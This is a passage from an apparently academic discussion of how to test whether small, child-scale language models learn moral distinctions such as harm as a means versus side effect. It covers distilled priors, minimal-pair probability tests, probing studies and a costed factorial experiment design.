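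The model includes the method of inference, the principles that carry weights, and a tendency to give other people's welfare at least some weight. Experience determines the size of the weights. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out that some societies consider favouring relatives corrupt, while others consider it a duty. In a distillation experiment, each task could involve one imaginary person with sampled weights. The network would see a few of that person's choices, such as giving a cookie to a brother instead of a stranger, and predict the next one.

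Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, turned this idea into a model that researchers could sample from directly. They applied it to the Moral Machine, the survey about self-driving cars. Each outcome has a value, which is the sum of its features (such as the number of children or doctors saved) multiplied by the respondent's weights. The probability that the respondent chooses to swerve is

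P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U))

where U is the value of swerving minus the value of staying on course. If U is 0 the choice is a coin toss, and if U is 2 the respondent swerves 88% of the time. Each respondent's weights come from a bell-shaped distribution around the average for their group, and the model also learns which weights tend to go together.

Kim and colleagues trained the model on each respondent's first eight decisions and predicted the other five. Its predictions improved as the number of respondents increased from 4 to 128. It outperformed a version that gave everyone the same weights and one that treated each respondent separately. The information it had learned about the group served as a prior, which helped it predict each person's other decisions from only eight.

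Distilling this model after fitting would give a network human moral data indirectly. The network would train on respondents sampled from the group averages, which by then summarize thousands of human moral decisions. Before fitting, Kim and colleagues centred every average on zero, so the model favoured neither saving children nor saving pets. Sampling from the unfitted model would teach a network only that people weigh such features and that members of a group tend to weigh them similarly.

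Neither model covers the distinction at the centre of Mikhail's argument, because their weights determine whose welfare counts and how much, and in both the sidetrack and footbridge cases one person dies and five live. A prior in Mikhail's style would instead generate rules about how the harm happened. Marinescu and colleagues' method could do this if the features were whether the agent acted or failed to act, whether they intended the harm, whether the harm was a means to their goal, and whether the victim consented. Nobody appears to have distilled a prior like this into a network.

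### One sampled rule

Suppose the model samples the rule "an act is wrong if it uses harm to someone as a means". It then generates three training cases and one test case and labels them using the rule.

| Case | Harm | Harm as a means | Touching | Indoors | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom trips Carl in the corridor so that the teacher will leave the cookies unguarded | yes | yes | yes | yes | wrong |
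| Ella pushes Max over in the yard so that the others will stop their game to help him | yes | yes | yes | no | wrong |
| Mia sets off the fire alarm to clear a smoky room, and the noise makes Ben cry | yes | no | no | yes | not wrong |
| Test: Zoe frightens Anna to tears with a story so that the teacher will leave the cookies unguarded | yes | yes | no | yes | ? |

Mia's case rules out "harm is wrong", and Ella's shows that the rule isn't only about what happens indoors. The sampled rule and "touching is wrong" are the only two one-condition rules that still fit all three training cases. They differ on Zoe's case, because she uses Anna's tears as a means without touching her.

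If the model samples rules about means four times as often as rules about touching, a Bayesian learner that considers only these two should assign an 80% probability to Zoe having acted wrongly. An ordinary network has no such prior favoring the rule about means. It may well learn the one about touching, since words like "trips" and "pushes" are easy to detect, and the small models that Proskurina and colleagues tested mostly followed superficial features.

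In the inner loop, a copy of the network trains on the cases of Tom, Ella and Mia and then classifies Zoe's. If it outputs "not wrong", the outer loop changes the starting settings so that a copy trained on the same three cases would come closer to "wrong". After thousands of sampled rules, the starting settings should bias the network toward rules about means.

However, the network in this example receives only columns of yeses and noes, so nothing in its input distinguishes a rule about harm as a means from a rule about green triangles. The bias is moral only if the second column still stands for harm as a means once the network is trained on English. Replacing the layers that handle words, as McCoy and Griffiths did, would break that link. Writing all the practice cases as English stories would preserve it, but thousands of stories with verdicts are moral training text, which the experiment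 is supposed to limit.

One solution would be to train two networks. The first would learn, from stories that contain no verdicts, to report who was hurt, by whom and for what purpose. The second would learn to judge from those reports, and researchers would train one version with the distilled bias and one without it. Both versions would receive the same reports, so only the bias would differ. This division resembles Mikhail's theory, in which people work out the structure of an act before they judge it.

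### When the prior contains the answers

The main objection is that researchers may be giving the network the answers. In the example, the network starts with odds of four to one in favour of the right rule because somebody chose those odds. If every sampled rule condemned harm as a means, the network could pass the footbridge case without reading any text about morality. That would show that distillation works, but it would show nothing about how children learn.

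A nativist could reply that children start with some of the answers, and that the experiment is meant to measure how much data those answers save. This is fair as long as researchers keep track of what they supplied, which they should do by testing the network before it reads any text and counting only what it learns afterwards. They could also have half of the sampled rules condemn harm as a means more than harm as a side effect, and the other half do the reverse. The network would then start out sensitive to the distinction but with no bias about which kind of harm is worse, so it would have to learn that from the text. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model similarly starts with the principles and learns their weights.

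A prior can be tiny and still contain the whole answer to a test, so its small size is not reassuring. McCoy and Griffiths note in the 2023 version of their paper that a single 21-kilobyte program generated all their practice data, while ordinary pretraining uses hundreds of gigabytes of text. But the sentence "harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect" takes up less than a tenth of a kilobyte.

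Comparing several networks would help show where any benefit comes from. Each would practise on the same number of tasks, with rules of the same length and the same share of cases labelled "wrong" or its equivalent, and then train on the same scarce text.

| Network | What it practises on | What it means if it matches the network with the full moral prior |
|---|---|---|
| No prior | Nothing | The moral prior saves no data |
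| Non-moral prior | Equally complex rules about something else, such as what counts as a tool | General practice at learning rules, or the concepts used in those rules, explains the benefit |
| Scrambled moral prior | The same moral features, with their frequencies shuffled so that touching matters often and means rarely | The benefit doesn't depend on favouring the right distinctions |
| Incomplete moral prior | Moral rules that never mention means | The benefit extends to a distinction that the researchers did not supply |

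The non-moral rules should also use the idea of a means. For example, a stick might count as a tool if someone uses it to reach a ball, but not if they knock it aside on the way. A network trained on such rules would learn to tell means from side effects without a bias towards treating the difference as morally relevant. If it then learned the doctrine of double effect as quickly as the network with the moral prior, that would support the empiricist view that children need only general concepts. The scrambled prior also tests Goodale and colleagues' explanation, because it uses the same mechanisms but favours different rules.

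A scrambled prior might do worse than no prior, because it would bias the network toward the wrong rules. Comparing the moral prior only with the scrambled one would then overstate its benefit. Researchers also need to test a network without a prior to tell how much the moral prior helped and how much the scrambled one hurt.

The incomplete prior is the hardest to design because moral features overlap. Anyone who uses harm as a means also intends it, so a network trained on rules about intended harm could judge the footbridge case correctly even if no rule mentioned means. Researchers would have to leave out intention as well, or test with cases in which the agent intends the harm for its own sake. If this network failed, it would also be unclear whether moral priors don't extend to new distinctions or distillation just works poorly outside the tasks it samples, as McCoy and Griffiths found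 with English.

### Justifying the bias

A prior that makes a network judge as people do is not necessarily a good one. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, examines how much computation different moral theories require. Stenseke argues that following rules can take much less computation than working out consequences, but only if the justification for the rules comes from elsewhere, such as divine command or enacted law. Gathering the knowledge needed to rely on such a source would be an enormous task, and people would dispute the result.

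The same argument applies to a distilled prior. The network needs less data because it doesn't have to learn that harm as a means matters. But its training also includes no reason why this should matter, so the people who wrote the sampling model have to provide one. Researchers studying children's minds only need to show that people plausibly have the bias, while designers of a system that gives advice or makes decisions also need to show that the bias is right. Philosophers still disagree about whether the doctrine of double effect is true.

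The weights in Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model raise the same problem. Building in a strong preference for relatives means siding with societies that consider such favouritism a duty over those that consider it corrupt. A strong prior could also make a learner slow to change. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point to attitudes towards same-sex marriage, which shifted within a generation in some places. A network with a strong prior based on the older attitudes would need more evidence to follow that shift than a network without one.

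A network without the prior has the same problem, because it takes its moral outlook from whatever text it is trained on, and nobody has justified that outlook either. An explicit prior at least lets people read the rules and argue about them before training starts. But if Goodale and colleagues or Well and colleagues are right, the bias that ends up in the network may differ from the one written in the sampling model. People who approved the written rules would then still have to test the network to find out what bias it has.

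## Testing moral generalization in small models

Benchmarks for testing the moral judgment of large language models don't work on small ones. A typical question describes a dilemma in adult vocabulary and requires a verdict in a set format. A network trained on 10 million words may fail because it can't interpret a word, keep track of who did what or follow the instruction. This is probably why Zlata scored near chance on parts of ETHICS.

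Developmental psychologists have the same trouble with children. They use the term "task demands" for the parts of a test that have nothing to do with the ability they want to measure. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured the effect of such demands on 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In the easier grammar test, they compared the probabilities a model gave to a correct and an incorrect sentence. In the harder one, they showed the model both sentences and asked which was more grammatical. Models generally did better on the easier test, and the gap tended to be wider in smaller models. They also tested saved copies of one model on analogies and word prediction, and found that the gap was wider early in training.

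The pattern had exceptions. In one family of models the gap barely changed with size, and for trick arithmetic questions the link with size was not statistically significant. The smallest model was about 15 times the size of Zlata, so applying the result to BabyLM models is an extrapolation, though a fairly safe one. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) concludes that failing to answer a prompt is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

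### Comparing probabilities

BLiMP avoids questions by comparing the probabilities of two sentences. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why this works for grammar. They write the probability of a sentence s as

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

Here m is a message someone might want to express, g is whether they express it grammatically, and the sum runs over every combination of the two. "The keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table" express the same message, so P(m) is about the same for both, and which one is more probable depends on the grammar. When the messages differ, P(m) can outweigh the grammar. A model may assign a higher probability to "He went to the store herself" than to "Cordelia went to the store herself" because people seldom write about anyone called Cordelia.

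Hu and colleagues discuss only grammar, but their formula rules out the simplest moral test, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to a sentence about a harmful act and one about a kind act. "Tom hit Anna" and "Tom hugged Anna" are both grammatical, so comparing their probabilities measures how often people write about hitting and hugging. A model trained on film subtitles might well assign "Tom hit Anna" the higher probability.

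A better test changes the story and keeps the verdict words the same. The footbridge case, for example, could become a playground story:

- **Means:** "The swing was about to hit the baby. Ella pushed Max in front of it, and it hit him instead. What Ella did was"
- **Side effect:** "The swing was about to hit the baby. Ella ran to catch it, though she knew she would knock Max over. What Ella did was"

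Researchers then compare the odds of "bad" against "good" after each story:

R = [P(bad | means) / P(good | means)] / [P(bad | side effect) / P(good | side effect)]

Suppose the model gives "bad" a probability of 0.02 and "good" 0.04 after the first story, and 0.01 and 0.08 after the second. "Good" is more probable both times, perhaps because it is a more common word. But the odds of "bad" are 1 to 2 after the first story and 1 to 8 after the second, so R is 4 and the model treats it as worse to use Max as a means. One pair is weak evidence, since the first story also contains "pushed", which could itself raise the odds of "bad". Researchers would need many pairs in which such words appear equally often on both sides.

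Probability can also be split among similar answers. When asked about a bad act, a model might put most of its probability on "mean" or "naughty" rather than "bad", and *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) warns that simple probability comparisons can mislead for this reason. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini address this by adding up the probabilities of 14 approving words and subtracting those of 14 disapproving ones. They also begin each prompt with two unrelated examples, one calling a sunny day at the beach good and the other calling a flat tire bad. In a model with a billion parameters, such examples raised the share of probability on evaluative words from 2–16% to 31–63%.

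The stories should use words and sentence patterns from the model's own training text. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) uses Zorro, a version of BLiMP that contains only words found in CHILDES. Matching the vocabulary may not be enough. In *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026), models scored high at telling a fitting verb from an unfitting one only when the test sentences came from the same kind of text as the training data. A model trained on family conversation could therefore fail a moral test written like a newspaper.

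### Checking that the model understood the facts

A model can't judge Ella if it fails to track that the swing hit Max, so each moral item needs a matching factual question in the same format. After either playground story, researchers could compare "The swing stopped when it hit Max" with "The swing stopped when Ella caught it". Each ending is right for a different story, so a model that always picks the same one gets exactly one question right. If researchers require both answers to be right, a model that guesses passes a quarter of the time, and adding a second pair of questions reduces that to one in sixteen.

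A model's moral answer is uninformative if it fails the factual questions, so a moral failure is much more interesting when the model passes them. Comparing a model trained without moral text to its matched control on the items that both understood is fairer than dropping the items that each one failed, because the first model might understand only the easiest stories and score well on those. Researchers should also report how many items each model failed.

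### Training cases that fit two rules

Comparing a model's verdicts shows which distinctions it already makes. To measure its inductive bias, researchers can teach it a new rule using examples that fit two rules, then see which rule it follows in cases where the two give different answers.

*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the version of this test on which Bebeshka and Zlata mostly followed superficial features. Warstadt and colleagues gave the test to language models they had trained on 1 million to 1 billion words, and to a public model trained on about 30 billion. They first checked that each model could learn the grammatical and the superficial features separately, and left out results from models that couldn't.

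Most models passed these checks even after little training, but only the one trained on 30 billion words relied on the grammatical features with any consistency, and even it often relied on the superficial ones. The models therefore needed far less text to detect a distinction than to generalize from it. Thirty billion words is about 300 times what a child hears by early adolescence. If moral features behave similarly, a model trained on as many words as a child hears may correctly identify that Ella used Max and still base its verdict on the word "pushed".

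For a moral version, suppose researchers want to know whether a model prefers "don't cause a spill" or "don't let a spill happen". They train it on short scenes with the label "broke the rule" or "kept the rule":

- Tom knocked the jar, and the paint spilled. (broke)
- Mia tipped the pot, and the glue spilled. (broke)
- Ben carried the jar to the sink. (kept)
- Sara saw a jar about to fall and caught it. (kept)

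Both rules fit all four scenes, and so does the shallow rule that any scene containing "spilled" is a violation. New scenes separate them:

| New scene | "Don't cause it" | "Don't let it happen" | Contains "spilled" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoe watched the jar tip and didn't catch it, and the paint spilled | kept | broke | broke |
| Zoe was asleep when the jar fell and the paint spilled | kept | kept | broke |
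| Zoe kicked the jar, and paint went all over the floor | broke | broke | kept |

The two rules about conduct give different answers only in the scene where Zoe watches. From that scene alone, researchers couldn't tell whether a model responds to the failure to prevent a spill or just to a particular word. They would also need to ask factual questions, such as whether Zoe could have caught the jar.

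If the model chooses "don't cause it", it agrees with the adults in Nichols's experiments, but that doesn't show a moral prior. A learner that follows the size principle would also choose this rule, because it is narrower. Researchers should therefore repeat the test with a category that has nothing to do with right and wrong, such as players who score a point in a game when a lamp goes on, whether they switch it on or only let it go on. If the model prefers the causal rule just as strongly there, it has a general bias toward causal rules.

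Researchers can also measure how strong the preference is. Warstadt and colleagues replaced a few of their 10,000 ambiguous training sentences with ones that supported only the grammatical rule. The models trained on a billion words typically switched to that rule after 10 to 30 such sentences. Those trained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 30 and 100, and those trained on 1 million never fully switched. In the moral version, researchers would include scenes like the one where Zoe watches, and count how many the model needs before it adopts the broader rule. A network with a built-in bias towards act-based rules should need more of them than a network without one.

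This test can rule out particular explanations but can't prove which rule a model follows. *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?* (2020) notes that some untested superficial rule could always make the same predictions. A model that passes all three of Zoe's scenes might have learned only that people who kick, knock or tip things break rules. Changing the verbs would test for that shortcut, but other possible shortcuts would always remain.

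### Other distinctions to test

Researchers can build similar tests for other distinctions, several of which appear in the list of factors from moral psychology in *MoCa* (2023).

In the test of means and side effects, every training violation would involve harm that someone foresaw and used as a means, while the new cases would involve harm that someone only foresaw. In the test of intended and accidental harm, every training violation would be deliberate, and in the new cases someone would cause the same injury by mistake. The factual question in this second test is what the person believed, and the BabyLM models that Dhole tested were unreliable on such questions.

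The psychologist Elliot Turiel distinguished moral rules from conventional ones partly by whether they depend on authority. If a teacher says that pyjamas are allowed today, wearing them to school is fine, but a teacher's permission doesn't make it fine to hit someone. To find out whether a model makes this distinction, researchers could train it on scenes in which children break both kinds of rule without permission, then test it on scenes in which the teacher has given permission. If the model excuses only the pyjamas, it has made the distinction, but if it excuses the hitting too, it has learned to defer to the teacher.

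People don't always show these distinctions as clearly as textbooks suggest. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) had people judge several versions of ten scenarios. Participants judged harm less permissible when it was a means and when it would not have happened anyway. The text reports no credible effect of whether the agent acted or failed to act, though the paper's table lists a small difference in the unexpected direction. On those scenarios, a model that ignores the difference between acts and omissions would match people better than one that follows the textbook.

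### What probes find inside a model

Researchers can also look for moral distinctions in a network's internal activity, without requiring an answer from the model. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained linear probes on 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B. Some probes had to separate sentences that differ in one loaded word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Others had to separate sentences in which milder words take their moral meaning from context, such as "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother" and the same sentence with "humiliate" in place of "protect".

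The table shows when average accuracy first reached 70%, the accuracy at the last of these checkpoints, and the score of a simple classifier that only counts words.

| Probe | Training step | Final accuracy | Word counts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded moral words | 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Positive and negative adjectives | 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Moral meaning from context | 5,000 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
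| Grammatical and ungrammatical | 6,000 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

The model seems to learn moral words first and to combine words into moral meanings later. But ranking the sets of sentences by how well word counts separate them gives the same order, so the order may only reflect how easy each set is to separate. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this and relies on a stronger test. The context sentences come in four types, which vary the motive, the person affected, the consequence or the roles. A probe trained on three types and tested on the fourth averaged 0.848, while a word-count classifier averaged 0.598.

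This is good evidence that the probe does more than memorize words, but it doesn't show that the model works out moral meaning from context. A word-count classifier treats "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" as unrelated, whereas a language model represents all three as somewhat unpleasant. A probe that detected unpleasant words could therefore transfer to a new type of sentence without combining the words' meanings. A stricter test would use the same words in different combinations. For example, giving bread to a hungry stranger is kinder than giving it to a wealthy one, but taking bread from the hungry stranger is crueller, so neither "hungry" nor "taking" alone determines how kind or cruel the act is.

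None of these measurements is at child scale either. The score of 0.848 comes from the finished model, after about 2.2 trillion tokens, and even by step 1,000 the model had trained on far more data than a child's budget. BabyLM's saved checkpoints would be more suitable, since they cover the first 100 million words.

Probe accuracy also stops being useful once it is close to its maximum, and on the loaded words it levelled off by step 4,000. Reblitz-Richardson therefore introduced a measure called fragility, which is found by adding random noise to the model's internal activity until a probe's accuracy falls below 60%. A distinction that survives more noise is less fragile.

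After a correction for the size of the numbers inside the network, the tolerated noise was nearly flat, at 13.8 at step 4,000 and 15.0 at step 36,000. Without the correction, it fell from 18.3 to 4.7, which at first seemed to reveal changes that accuracy had missed. Most of that fall happened because the numbers shrank, and the same noise disturbs small numbers more than large ones.

The most relevant fragility experiment compares ways of teaching morality. Reblitz-Richardson further trained copies of the step-1,000 checkpoint on fables and fairy tales, on statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on non-moral writing by Darwin. Probe accuracy was almost the same for all three (0.740, 0.750 and 0.750), but the copy trained on statements tolerated less noise. With the correction for size, it tolerated 1.37 units, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the two copies trained on natural prose. Its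 difference from the fable copy was 0.44 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.91), so the effect is barely statistically significant.

Darwin's prose, which has no moral lesson, left the moral distinction about as robust as the fables did. The statements probably did worse because they repeat a few templates that the model could memorize. The experiment therefore doesn't show that children learn morality better from stories than from being told. It also doesn't show what a model can learn from fables alone, because all three copies had already been trained on 2 billion tokens.

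### Machinery shared with other norms

A probe that separates "betrayed" from "greeted" might be detecting morality or bad behaviour of any kind. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* offers some evidence for something specifically moral. It measured how closely the internal directions for six moral foundations align, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a set of non-moral concepts. However, those concepts were not other kinds of norms, and the moral directions could align because of emotional intensity, since betrayal and cruelty are upsetting as well as wrong.

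Liga and colleagues compared morality with other norms. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ morally ("comforting" or "mocking" a crying child) or in prudence, manners, taste or evidence ("greeting" or "avoiding" the host of a party). Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and 227 pairs, including some that involve no norm, passed the checks. The researchers then tested 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

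They studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier words to the current one. They ran a model on the worse phrase, copied in one head's output from the better phrase, and recorded how much the model's verdict changed. They had used a separate set of pairs to pick the ten heads in each model that seemed most specific to moral answers. Those heads accounted for about the same share of the effect on moral pairs as on other normative pairs. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 when the prompt ended in "is morally" and 0.90 when it ended in "is".

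The models also depended on these heads. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, removing them reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37% to 39%, while removing ten random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%. A less careful researcher could easily have called them moral heads. In one model, a simple comparison with neutral prompts identified 442 of 512 heads as responding more to moral prompts, mainly because nearly every head has a larger effect on those prompts.

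The models can distinguish morality from manners even though they use the same machinery for both. When Liga and colleagues asked what a phrase was "a matter of", the models' most probable answer matched the human raters' choice 81% to 92% of the time. Removing the internal direction for the moral category weakened moral preferences by 2% to 11% in seven of eight models, so identifying which standard applies contributes only a little to the verdict.

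Evidence of a specifically moral ability requires a difference between a model's results on moral cases and on matched cases of prudence or etiquette. A correct moral verdict, or a component that changes one, isn't enough to show this. Corpus ablation needs the same comparison. If removing moral text harms judgments about prudence and etiquette as much as moral judgments, the filter has probably removed evaluative language in general.

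Shared heads fit the empiricist idea that moral judgment is one use of a general ability to evaluate conduct. They don't refute Mikhail, who could reply that people have an innate faculty for analysing an act and a general one for approving or disapproving of the result. The models are also far larger than BabyLM models and trained on far more text, so we don't yet know whether small networks share heads in the same way.

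### Distractions, familiar stories and moral talk

Morally irrelevant details can also change a model's answers on a moral test. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short passages about subjects such as a foul smell or a pleasant picnic before moral questions. In clear-cut cases, unpleasant passages lowered the probability that Llama-3.2-3B chose the moral action by more than 30 percentage points on average. Neutral passages also lowered this model's score, so that figure overstates the effect of unpleasantness. The largest drop in any model from unpleasant passages, compared with neutral ones, was around 10 points. GPT-4.1 was mostly unaffected.

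Irrelevant details will probably affect a small model's verdicts more than Llama's, so the two stories in a pair should share all of them. Researchers should also repeat some pairs with different weather, names and places. If these changes shift the verdicts as much as changing the harm from a means to a side effect does, the results don't show that the model distinguishes between the two.

Familiar stories present a different risk, because models may have memorized them. In *MORABLES*, Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose the right moral for 709 fables, most of them from the Western tradition. GPT-4o scored 84.0%. Its score fell to 71.7% when the researchers swapped the characters, added misleading traits, inserted empty sentences such as "Patterns persist as patterns", and included wrong answers that matched these changes. They suspect that models rely partly on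 memory of the fables.

The results don't clearly show memorization. Swapping the characters alone lowered the score only to 82.2%, and most of the remaining drop came with edits that would distract even a reader who had never read the fable. But a model could still recognize the fable of the mountain that gives birth to a mouse when the characters are a volcano and a rat, so the small drop doesn't rule out memorization either. With a small training corpus, researchers can avoid this problem by searching the text for each test story and writing new ones.

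New test stories also need new phrasing. *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) trained classifiers to tell whether a moral question appealed to a rule or to consequences. On questions built from the same templates as the training data, both a word-count classifier and a probe of the model's internal activity scored 100%. On 32 questions with fresh wording, the word-count classifier fell to 50% and the probe to 59.4%. Random guessing would match or beat the probe's 19 correct answers about one time in five.

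Models can also talk about morality in ways that don't match their choices. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, collected more than 600 answers to classic dilemmas from 13 large models. Another language model sorted the answers by psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The two highest stages accounted for 86% of the answers, compared with about 20% for human adults. Reasons and choices mostly went together, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, but some models gave high-stage reasons for choices the researchers linked to lower stages.

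That mismatch is hard to interpret, because Kohlberg classified people by their reasons, and people at the same stage can make opposite choices. The high-flown language is easier to explain as a product of post-training, which BabyLM models don't normally go through. Still, it is a good reason not to grade a model on its justifications for its verdicts.

If a small model has had no post-training, the verdict it gives after an act is a better measure of its morals than the act it chooses. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) reports that the base version of OLMo-3 already violates norms more in its actions than in its judgments. A base model continues text, and the people in its training text often do things that they would condemn. A story in which Tom takes the last cookie is realistic, so a model can predict it without approving of it.

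### Children or adults

Kasat and colleagues compared models with adults, which makes sense for systems that have read more than any adult. But Mikhail's argument concerns what children come to know from limited experience, so a test of it with a child-scale model should compare the model with children who have heard about as much language. Those are children between two and five for a model trained on 10 million words, and twelve-year-olds for one trained on 100 million.

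Comparing a model with adults rather than children can reverse the result. In the study by Partington and colleagues, five- and six-year-olds mostly ignored group size. A model trained on 10 million words that did the same would look deficient compared with adults, even though its behavior would be normal for a five-year-old. Adults are the better standard for testing whether more text can eventually bring a model without a moral prior to mature human judgment.

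Researchers would have to collect the children's answers themselves, using the same stories and the same choice between two endings. Published results for children mostly come from tasks with puppets, pictures and interviews, which make different demands than comparing two sentences. Reading the playground stories aloud to five-year-olds and twelve-year-olds would also show how much children of each age agree with one another. If a typical twelve-year-old gives the majority verdict on 80% of the stories, a model that also scores 80% has done as well as that child, and its different answers on the other 20% are not evidence that it lacks a moral prior.

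## A combined experiment and how to read its possible results

Separate experiments on the data budget, the moral text and the moral prior would not show how the three interact. A network with the prior might need less moral text, and one trained on far more text of every kind might need neither the prior nor the moral text. To measure these trade-offs, researchers would have to vary all three in one experiment. The design below is a proposal that nobody appears to have run.

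| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
| Prior | None, a moral prior, or an equally complex non-moral prior |
| Corpus | Intact, moral content removed, or matched text removed |
| Budget | 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion or 10 billion words |

There are 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 combinations. Training each from five random starts would produce 180 models, which would all be tested on the same set of new moral cases.

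Suppose that, at 100 million words, networks without a prior agree with people on 70% of the cases when matched text is removed from their training data, but on only 50% when moral text is removed. Removing the moral text then lowers agreement by 20 points more than removing matched text does. If networks with the moral prior score 75% and 70%, the difference is only 5 points, so the prior makes up for 15 of the 20. If the non-moral prior does the same, the benefit doesn't depend on the prior being about morality.

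### What to hold fixed

A larger budget usually changes the kind of text as well as the amount. The 28.4 million words of family conversation in the 2026 BabyLM corpus are 28% of a 100-million-word corpus but would be 0.3% of a 10-billion-word one. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) describes a study in which speech to children fell from 40% of a 10-million-word corpus to 18% of a 50-million-word one.

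Text from the web usually makes up the difference. In *Bigger is not always better*, Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025) note that 17% of Llama 3's training text was computer code, and that web text probably includes linguistics books that discuss the sentences researchers use as tests. They also doubt that anyone could easily assemble enough clean English text to train a mainstream large model.

Researchers should therefore assemble the 10-billion-word corpus first and draw the smaller ones from it at random, so that the mixture stays the same. But the 100-million-word corpus would then resemble web text more than the language a child encounters. To see how much this matters, researchers could train an extra set of models only on BabyLM's family conversations and children's stories, which total about 54 million words.

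Every network should also have the same design and size and make the same number of passes over its corpus, say ten. Distillation has worked better in LSTMs than in transformers, so researchers may have to use LSTMs throughout. Saving copies of each network during training would help to separate the effect of new text from the effect of repetition, since a network with a 1-billion-word corpus has read as much after one pass as a network with a 100-million-word corpus after ten.

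Training every network with identical settings can favour one corpus over another. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter network on two versions of a web corpus, one with duplicates removed more strictly. The looser version gave better results at one learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training, but the stricter version gave better results at a slightly higher rate.

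They explain this with an approximation for how one training step changes the error on new text:

change ≈ −η·g + (η²/2)·k

Here η is the learning rate, g measures how well a step that lowers error on the training text also lowers it on the new text, and k measures the curvature of the error in that direction. Suppose corpus A has g = 3 and k = 4, and corpus B has g = 2 and k = 1. At η = 0.1, A lowers the error on the new text by 0.28 and B by about 0.20. At η = 0.8, B lowers it more, by 1.28 compared with 1.12 for A.

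Wang and colleagues found that training with a very small learning rate makes rankings of corpora more reliable. Doing so here could mislead, because small updates keep a network close to its starting settings, which would make a distilled prior last longer and look more valuable. It would be better to try the same set of learning rates in every condition, as Misra and Mahowald did with four rates for each version of their corpus. Researchers should choose the best rate by the error on ordinary held-out text, never by the moral score, and repeat the search at each budget. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, the programmer Andrej Karpathy reports that tuning on small models did not transfer to larger ones.

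Unequal tuning could easily produce a false result. *Pre-Training Under Infinite Compute* (Kim, 2026) reports that better training methods, including tuning and combining several networks, needed 5.17 times less data than a baseline, and none of these methods is specific to any subject. If researchers applied them only to the networks with the moral prior, a useless prior could appear to save 80% of the data.

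### How many random starts

For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained networks of five sizes, with ten random starts for each size. Two of the 50 runs were clear outliers, and both had sudden spikes in training error. At that rate, 180 runs would include about seven outliers. Researchers should decide beforehand to rerun any model with such a spike, whatever its moral score.

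Networks of the same size with similar total scores often disagreed about individual questions. Their agreement was about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A list of the stories that one network misjudged would therefore be weak evidence about its prior or its corpus.

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that scores on most tasks could have a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points between random starts. If moral scores vary that much, five runs per condition would detect a true 4-point difference about 80% of the time but would usually miss a 2-point one.

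The choice of matched text also adds noise. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), redrawing a random selection of training text made scores vary with a standard deviation of at most 0.56 points, about as much as changing the random start did. Researchers can average out this noise without extra training runs by removing a different random set of matched text for each of the five starts.

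### What it would cost

Misra and Mahowald trained a transformer with 97 million parameters on 100 million words. Twenty passes through the text took 21 hours on one A40, a mid-range graphics processor, so ten passes would take about 10.5 hours. Training times in the table are assumed to grow in proportion to the amount of text. The dollar figures use a rate of $3 per hour, which Karpathy paid per processor for much faster H100s, so they are probably too high.

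| Budget | Hours per model | Hours for 45 models | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | 1 | 47 | $140 |
| 100 million words | 10.5 | 473 | $1,400 |
| 1 billion words | 105 | 4,725 | $14,000 |
| 10 billion words | 1,050 | 47,250 | $142,000 |

The total is about 52,500 hours and $157,000. Trying four learning rates in each condition would raise the cost to about $250,000, because each condition would need eight runs instead of five, with the best trial counting as one of the five. The estimate excludes distilling the priors and filtering the text. Having a large model read 10 billion words would cost about $40,000 at the price given earlier, so a word list and a small classifier would probably have to do most of the filtering.

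A network with 97 million parameters may also be too small for the largest budget. Van der Wal and colleagues found that all their model sizes except the largest, 410 million parameters, lost accuracy at some point between about 20 billion and 200 billion tokens of training. Ten passes over 10 billion words is roughly 130 billion tokens, which falls within that range. Using 410 million parameters throughout would take about four times as much compute.

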